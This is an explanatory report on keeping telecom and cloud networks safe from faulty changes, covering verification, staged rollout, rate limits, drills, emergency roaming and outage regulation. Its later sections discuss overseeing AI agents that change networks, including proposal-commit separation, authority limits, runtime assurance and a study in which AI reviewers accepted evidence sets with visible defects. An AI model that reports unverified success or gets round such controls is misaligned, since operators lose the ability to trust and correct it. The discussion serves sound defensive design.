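Auge, Betts and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aether* that common automation tools check whether a configuration is correctly written, but not what it will do to the network. In January 2026, for example, Cloudflare made a correctly written configuration change that leaked Meta's routes.

Formal verification calculates the effect of a change in advance. Alibaba has used a system called Hoyan for this on its worldwide network since 2018. Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *New Evolution of Hoyan*, describe how it works:

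1. Each day Hoyan builds a model of the network from the routers' actual configurations, the routes they receive and the traffic they carry.
2. It applies the planned commands to the model and works out which routes every router would then hold.
3. It sends the recorded traffic through the model to find the path of each flow and the load on each link.
4. It compares the result with conditions that engineers have written, such as "no link is overloaded". If a condition fails, it produces an example of a route or path that breaks it.

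One planned change was supposed to move a list of IPv6 prefixes from one internet provider to another. Hoyan predicted that the prefixes would move, but also that some links would be overloaded, because an engineer had typed "ip-prefix" instead of "ipv6-prefix". Routers from the manufacturer involved would have responded to that mistake by applying the new rule to every IPv6 prefix.

Incorrect commands accounted for 37.5% of the risks that Hoyan detected in 2024, and flawed plans for 34.4%. Another 15.6% came from old mistakes on routers that nobody planned to touch. These mistakes were harmless, but a planned change nearby would have activated them, so a reviewer who checked only the new commands would probably have missed them.

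Misconfiguration once caused 56% of Alibaba's network incidents and now causes 5%, according to Yuan and colleagues, who work for the company. If the number of other incidents stayed the same, incidents from misconfiguration fell by about 96%. The researchers do not publish absolute numbers, however, and Alibaba may have improved other things as well.

A verifier checks only the conditions that engineers give it. At Alibaba, an engineer described what should change but forgot to add that everything else should stay the same. Alibaba's verifier, Hoyan, approved the plan, but other routes changed too, and the company had to reverse the change. A condition that nothing else should change would have flagged Cloudflare's leak, and probably Rogers's deletion of a filter in 2022.

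Verification can also delay work. When Hoyan rejects a complicated change, experts have to find the faulty line themselves, which sometimes takes days. *Astragalus* (Gu, 2026) addresses this problem with automatic repair.

These calculations do not run the routers' own software, so they would miss a programming defect like AT&T's in 1990. Some simulated copies of a network, often called digital twins, do run it. The Swiss carrier Swisscom once had an outage after a routine change that had passed the company's laboratory tests. Outshift, a unit of the equipment maker Cisco, later recreated the change in a digital twin, where AI agents identified the mistake. This is weak evidence, because the companies already knew the change had failed, and Cisco's account does not include the number of harmless changes the system would have rejected.

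A twin also has to match the real network. In their survey of network automation, Zhang and colleagues warn that a twin that has drifted from the real network can create false confidence.

### Staged rollout, rate limits and automatic reversal

Staged rollout applies a change to a small part of a system first and widens it only if nothing breaks. Cloudflare already released software this way, but many of its settings reached the whole network at once. On November 18, 2025, a data file for its bot detection caused a worldwide outage because the company's software could not read it. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* describes the tool the company built in response, which releases settings gradually, monitors the effect and reverses them if something goes wrong. The company expects the same file would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected the problem.

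The delay from health checks can be short. @Scale's *Limiting the Blast Radius* describes two rounds of checks at Meta, one lasting 10 to 20 minutes and the other 10 minutes. More than 95% of configuration changes still go live in under 30 minutes. In one case, a change broke logins in one region, and the checks stopped it from spreading to the others. A half-hour delay matters more when the change is a security patch for a flaw that attackers are already using.

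Staged rollout helps only if the fault appears in an early stage. If a share *p* of machines is vulnerable and the first stage has *n* machines chosen at random, the chance that it includes at least one vulnerable machine is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 10% of the machines are vulnerable and the first stage has 20, the chance that it includes at least one vulnerable machine is 88%. But the fault may also need particular conditions to appear. Microsoft's gateway defect appeared under heavy load, about four months after the company began installing it.

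A rate limit caps how many changes a program can make in a given time, whatever the reason for them. In February 2026 Cloudflare's faulty cleanup program withdrew about 22 prefixes a minute. If the program had needed a person's approval after the first 50 withdrawals, it would have stopped in just over two minutes instead of running for 50. Tuber and Trumic describe plans for a similar circuit breaker, which would halt changes that are too fast or too broad. Such limits could also hold up repairs, which can be very large changes too. To restore some customers, Cloudflare had to send settings to every machine in its network.

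Automatic reversal restores the previous settings when measurements get worse. Many routers have a simpler form, a timer that undoes a change after a few minutes unless the engineer confirms it. If the change cuts off the engineer's access, the engineer can't confirm it, so the router restores the old settings. At Rogers, the flood took about 15 minutes to overwhelm every core router, so a ten-minute timer might have saved part of the core.

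Restoring the old settings does not undo every effect of a faulty change. In 2024, AT&T reversed such a change in about two hours but needed another ten to reconnect its customers. Cloudflare's cleanup program deleted data, which engineers can restore quickly only from a saved copy, so the company plans to keep snapshots of its customers' settings.

### Containing a fault that gets through

Some operators divide a service into independent cells, each with its own machines and its own share of the users. A fault that stays inside one of ten equal cells affects a tenth of the users. Cloudflare has divided the system that runs its customers' programs this way, and sends updates to customers on the free plan first. After its outage, Rogers decided to build separate core networks for mobile and fixed-line customers, but had not finished when Xona Partners reviewed its network, according to Cartt.ca.

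Overlapping cells can limit the damage further. Suppose a service has eight servers and assigns two to each customer, which allows 28 possible pairs. If one customer's request crashes both servers assigned to that customer, only customers with the same pair, about one in 28, lose service completely. Everyone else still has at least one working server. With four separate cells of two servers each, one customer in four would have lost service.

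This arrangement works well against a single harmful message, like the flight plan that stopped Britain's system in 2023, but does not help against a defect that every server encounters at once. Cells of any kind also need working barriers between them, and Microsoft's regional barrier was not working in November 2026. Cells are also expensive, because each needs its own spare capacity.

Load shedding, or refusing some requests, would have helped AT&T in 2024, when more than 125 million devices tried to register at once. If the network could handle 10,000 registrations a second, reconnecting the devices in an orderly way would still have taken about three and a half hours, but the registration systems might not have failed. Operators have to decide in advance who waits, and refusing a request has to take much less work than answering it.

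Static stability means equipment keeps running on its last good settings when the control plane fails. During Amazon's outage in October 2025, rented servers that were already running kept working, although customers could not start new ones. Similarly, a BGP extension called graceful restart lets a router keep using a neighbor's routes for a set time while the neighbor's routing software restarts.

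However, old settings become less accurate. If the neighbor has actually failed, traffic sent to it is lost until the time runs out. Sometimes there are no old settings to use, so Cloudflare has also decided whether each service should then stop or continue with reduced functions. Its bot detection would let all traffic through, because admitting some bots is better than an outage. A filter that protects a bank might have to block everything.

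### Access, manual procedures and drills

Out-of-band management usually gives engineers a path to their equipment over another company's lines or a mobile modem. It would have saved hours at Rogers in 2022, but at Facebook in 2021 the out-of-band access failed along with the main network. It is useful only if it shares nothing with the main network and someone tests it regularly. Since its 2022 outage, Rogers has given its incident teams backup communications from other providers.

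Engineers must also be able to log in during an outage. Cloudflare protects its internal systems with its own products, so an outage could lock out the people who have to fix it. The company has created emergency login routes for 18 key services, and more than 200 employees practiced using them on April 7, 2026. Each route is another entrance the company has to protect.

Practice matters because a backup can fail just because staff don't know how to switch to it. On June 25, 2023, a fault disrupted the system BT uses to answer Britain's 999 emergency calls. Staff failed on their first attempt to switch to the backup because the instructions were poor and they did not know the procedure well. Nearly 14,000 calls failed over ten and a half hours. Ofcom, the British telecom regulator, fined BT £17.5 million.

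Good preparation shortens an outage but does not prevent one. *Staff Letter addressed to Jason Ball*, sent to Rogers by Canada's telecom regulator, the CRTC, reports the reviewers' opinion that careful change management would be the most effective way to avoid a repeat of the 2022 outage. BIV's *CRTC posts independent report on Rogers outage, says company made necessary changes* reports that Rogers later implemented all of the reviewers' additional recommendations.

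### Other carriers, other clocks and other suppliers

Emergency roaming lets customers of a failed carrier use a competitor's network. Two months after the Rogers outage, Canada's main carriers agreed to provide it. US rules require mobile carriers to have roaming agreements for disasters and to test them, but the duty applies only after officials activate it, which may be too late for a sudden software failure.

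Roaming is hardest to arrange when a carrier's core has failed, because the other network normally relies on the customer's own carrier to identify the phone. Bell and Telus offered to help in July 2022, but Rogers could not move its customers to their networks because it could not reach its central user database. Capacity is also a problem, since the remaining carriers have to handle 50% more traffic if a carrier with a third of all users fails. Emergency calls are easier, because a network can carry them without identifying the caller and they add little load.

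Backup time sources protect networks that take their time from GPS. One is eLoran, which uses powerful ground transmitters whose low-frequency signals are much harder to drown out than satellite signals. It would have helped against the GPS error of January 2016 as long as its own clocks did not depend on GPS. Britain has funded work on a national eLoran system, but the United States shut down its older Loran stations in 2010. eLoran needs large transmitters, and every site that relies on it needs a new receiver.

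Two time sources are enough to reveal an error but not to show which source is wrong. With three, a device can follow the two that agree. A good local clock can serve as the third for a while.

Using different suppliers for the main system and its backup reduces the risk of a common-mode failure like the one that stopped Britain's flight-plan system. But the operator then has two sets of software to buy, maintain and learn. The boundary between two suppliers' products can also cause trouble, as it did in the FAA's network in November 2026. Using two suppliers is therefore most useful when the two systems run separately and either can do the whole job.

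### Separating an AI agent's proposal from the change

An AI agent can use all of these protections, but it also needs some of its own. Zhang and colleagues recommend separating the agent that proposes a change from the system that commits it. The agent records the proposed change, its assumptions and how to undo the change. Ordinary software then checks the proposal against fixed rules and either carries it out or refers it to a person.

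Part of this design is already in use. Meta has used Confucius, a system of software agents, in its network for two years, and it supports more than 60 applications. The agents plan a series of steps, and the system verifies the plan before any step that could change the network. But most systems in which a language model sets goals for a network controller are still prototypes or are being tested in laboratories.

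*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes agents that repair faults in a large cloud network without human approval. Malik works on networking for Microsoft's Azure cloud. Fixed limits restrict how often the agents act and how many devices they can affect at once. Before a repair, the system checks that enough spare equipment would remain if the device went out of service. If the agents fail too often at one kind of fault, they automatically lose some of their authority over it.

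According to Malik, the agents resolve more than 90% of well-understood faults. They make unnecessary repairs in fewer than 5% of cases, and none of these has affected customers. The paper does not give the number of repairs, which makes the safety record hard to judge. If the agents had made 300 repairs without serious harm, the true rate of harmful repairs could still be as high as about 1%, whereas after 300,000 it would be at most about 0.001%.

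A fixed limit on how many devices an agent can change per hour helps even when the agent is wrong about everything, unless one bad change can spread by itself. Rogers needed 14 hours to find the cause of its outage. In that time, an agent limited to ten devices an hour could change at most 140, compared with more than 1,600 sites in the national carrier scenario.

### Checking whether the change worked

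An agent may also be wrong about whether its change succeeded. In *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026) built a system called EvidenceNet that takes this decision away from the agents. Engineers first list the observations that would prove success, for example that each of two routers recognizes the other as a neighbor. After the change, ordinary software collects these observations and records the time and place of each. Any later change makes them invalid. The system accepts the work as complete only if every observation passes fixed rules and an AI reviewer agrees. Otherwise, the agents get one attempt at a repair.

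The researchers tested EvidenceNet on small laboratory networks. In 45 runs, it accepted all 32 changes that had worked and rejected all 13 that had not. They also gave it 27 sets of observations that looked satisfactory but were outdated, came from the wrong router or included a substituted record. A method that checked only the content accepted all 27, while the fixed rules rejected all of them.

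The AI reviewer contributed little. In another test, two language models reviewed 24 sets of observations containing four kinds of visible defect, such as an outdated snapshot, and accepted every set. A simple program written to detect those defects rejected all 24. It would not detect other kinds, so operators have to add rules as they discover new problems. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on a second AI model for a check that ordinary software can do.

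Runtime assurance supervises decisions while the network is running. The idea comes from safety-critical machines in which a simple, trusted controller takes over when a more advanced one can no longer guarantee safety. Belter and Głąbowski propose a version for networks with many AI controllers. In their version, each decision comes with the assumptions behind it, and a separate layer rechecks those assumptions just before the decision takes effect.

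If one controller plans to switch off some radio capacity at a quiet time and another then predicts a surge in traffic, the assurance layer could delay the change, reject it, or reduce the equipment's power instead of switching it off. If the change had already taken effect, the layer could reverse it.

The checks have to fit into the time available:

decision time + checking time + execution time ≤ time limit

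Some radio controllers must act within 100 milliseconds. If the decision takes 60 milliseconds and its execution 20, at most 20 milliseconds remain for the checks. The number of possible conflicts also grows quickly, since *N* controllers form *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, or 190 pairs for 20 controllers.

Belter and Głąbowski have not built this system, measured the delay it would cause, or settled how to set priorities between controllers with different goals. Bilal and colleagues propose a contract for each level of authority. It specifies the agent's tools, the evidence the agent must provide, the number of actions it may take and how to reverse them. Networks have long used individual parts of that contract, but there is much less evidence that the parts work together when an AI agent makes the changes.

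### When a device should keep running

Protective routines cut off millions of people on the Optus and AT&T networks, but Rogers's core routers crashed because they lacked one. Changing what a routine does is therefore usually better than removing it. Disconnecting a device makes sense if it is harming others or if something else can take over its work, but less so if many devices detect the same problem at once.

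Envoy, a widely used program that distributes requests among servers, normally avoids servers that fail a health check. If fewer than half of the servers pass, by default it ignores the results and sends requests to all of them. A similar rule could have kept Facebook's DNS sites announcing their addresses in 2021, but the sites would have needed a way to learn one another's status without the failed backbone.

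For the kinds of failure in these outages, the safer responses would probably be:

| Device and problem | Safer response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Phone tower that has lost its core network | Stop transmitting | Phones can make emergency calls through another carrier |
| Router that receives too many routes | Refuse the excess and keep the connection | The routes it already has still work |
| Server that cannot read new settings | Keep the old ones | They worked until now |
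| Program that cannot process one flight plan | Set the plan aside, and stop if several fail in a row | Controllers need the other plans |
| Device that floods its neighbors | Disconnect | It is disrupting working equipment |
| AI agent that loses contact with its supervisors | Finish or undo the current step, then stop | The network can run without it for a while |

These responses have drawbacks too. A tower that shuts down after every brief interruption would cut off customers needlessly, so it should wait a little before shutting down. Shutting down a tower does not help anyone in areas with only one carrier. Routers that refuse excess routes may end up with different sets of routes, and traffic could then circle between them.

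### Outage and emergency-call rules

Most binding rules concern what a carrier must do after an outage starts. In the United States, phone companies generally have two hours to notify the FCC of an outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and could affect 900,000 user-minutes, such as 30,000 users for 30 minutes. If the outage could affect 911, they must warn the emergency call centers within 30 minutes. Companies that run 911 networks must also certify every year that they have dealt with shared cable routes, backup power and network monitoring. The FCC normally keeps outage reports confidential, so the public cannot use them to learn how often autonomous software was involved.

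The CRTC (2025) adopted final outage reporting rules for Canada in September 2025. They replaced interim rules from March 2023, according to the CRTC's *Backgrounder* (2025). Carriers must report a major outage to the CRTC within two hours and, if it affects 911, alert emergency call centers within 30 minutes, according to Cartt.ca. A later CRTC decision (2026) concerns the procedure for these alerts.

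Canada has not yet decided whether to regulate network design. The CRTC (2025) opened a consultation on how carriers should build and operate networks to make them more resilient. In the Canadian Telecommunications Association's *Reply CRTC 2025-226* (August 26, 2026), the carriers argue that the evidence does not establish a systemic problem requiring new mandatory measures. They would have to pay for such measures, but they are right that one severe outage does not show how common the weaknesses are.

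Australia has gone further in regulating how equipment behaves. After the Optus outages, it tightened its rules so that towers that lose contact with their core network must stop transmitting, so that phones can reach Triple Zero through another carrier. Since November 2025, carriers have also had to share outage information with the emergency services in real time. A new official, the Triple Zero Custodian, oversees the emergency-call system.

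British law requires carriers to identify and reduce risks to the availability of their networks, prepare for failures and report serious ones to the regulator, Ofcom. They must also do everything necessary to keep emergency calls working. Ofcom's 2024 resilience guidance covers the control and management planes, and Ofcom can take it into account when investigating an outage.

The European Union's NIS2 directive covers operators of telecom networks, air traffic control and satellite ground stations. They must manage risks, including those from their suppliers, and plan how to keep their services running. After a significant incident, they must give an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller report within 72 hours and a final report within a month after that. Many member states missed the October 2024 deadline for writing the directive into national law.

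The EU's critical-entities directive covers resilience to every kind of disruption, from storms to sabotage. Member states had until July 17, 2026, to identify the organizations it applies to. Those organizations then have ten months to put resilience measures in place, so some duties will not apply until 2027. Most telecom duties fall under NIS2 instead.

### Rules for autonomous changes

These outage rules apply whether a person, a script or an AI agent made the faulty change. None of them appears to limit what autonomous software may change without approval. The closest to such a limit is in a 2024 EU regulation that adds detail to NIS2 for cloud companies, data centers and some other digital services. Depending on the risk, these providers must test configuration changes and assess their possible effects before making them. That should include changes by an AI agent, but the regulation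 does not cover ordinary phone carriers.

The EU's AI Act addresses autonomy more directly by requiring human oversight and automatic logging for high-risk AI, which includes AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure. But an agent that reroutes traffic may not count as a safety component. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these requirements to as late as December 2027.

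Official guidance is more specific but not binding. In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and other agencies published principles for using AI in operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to keep people responsible for important decisions, test AI before relying on it and be able to continue safely when it fails. The guidance is mainly for sites such as power plants and factories, but much of it would also suit a telephone network.

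The telecom industry is also writing rules for itself. In October 2026, TM Forum announced a certification for trustworthy AI with ten founding operators, according to TelecomTV. The certification is voluntary, but operators that seek it have to show how their controls work in practice and provide evidence that they are effective.
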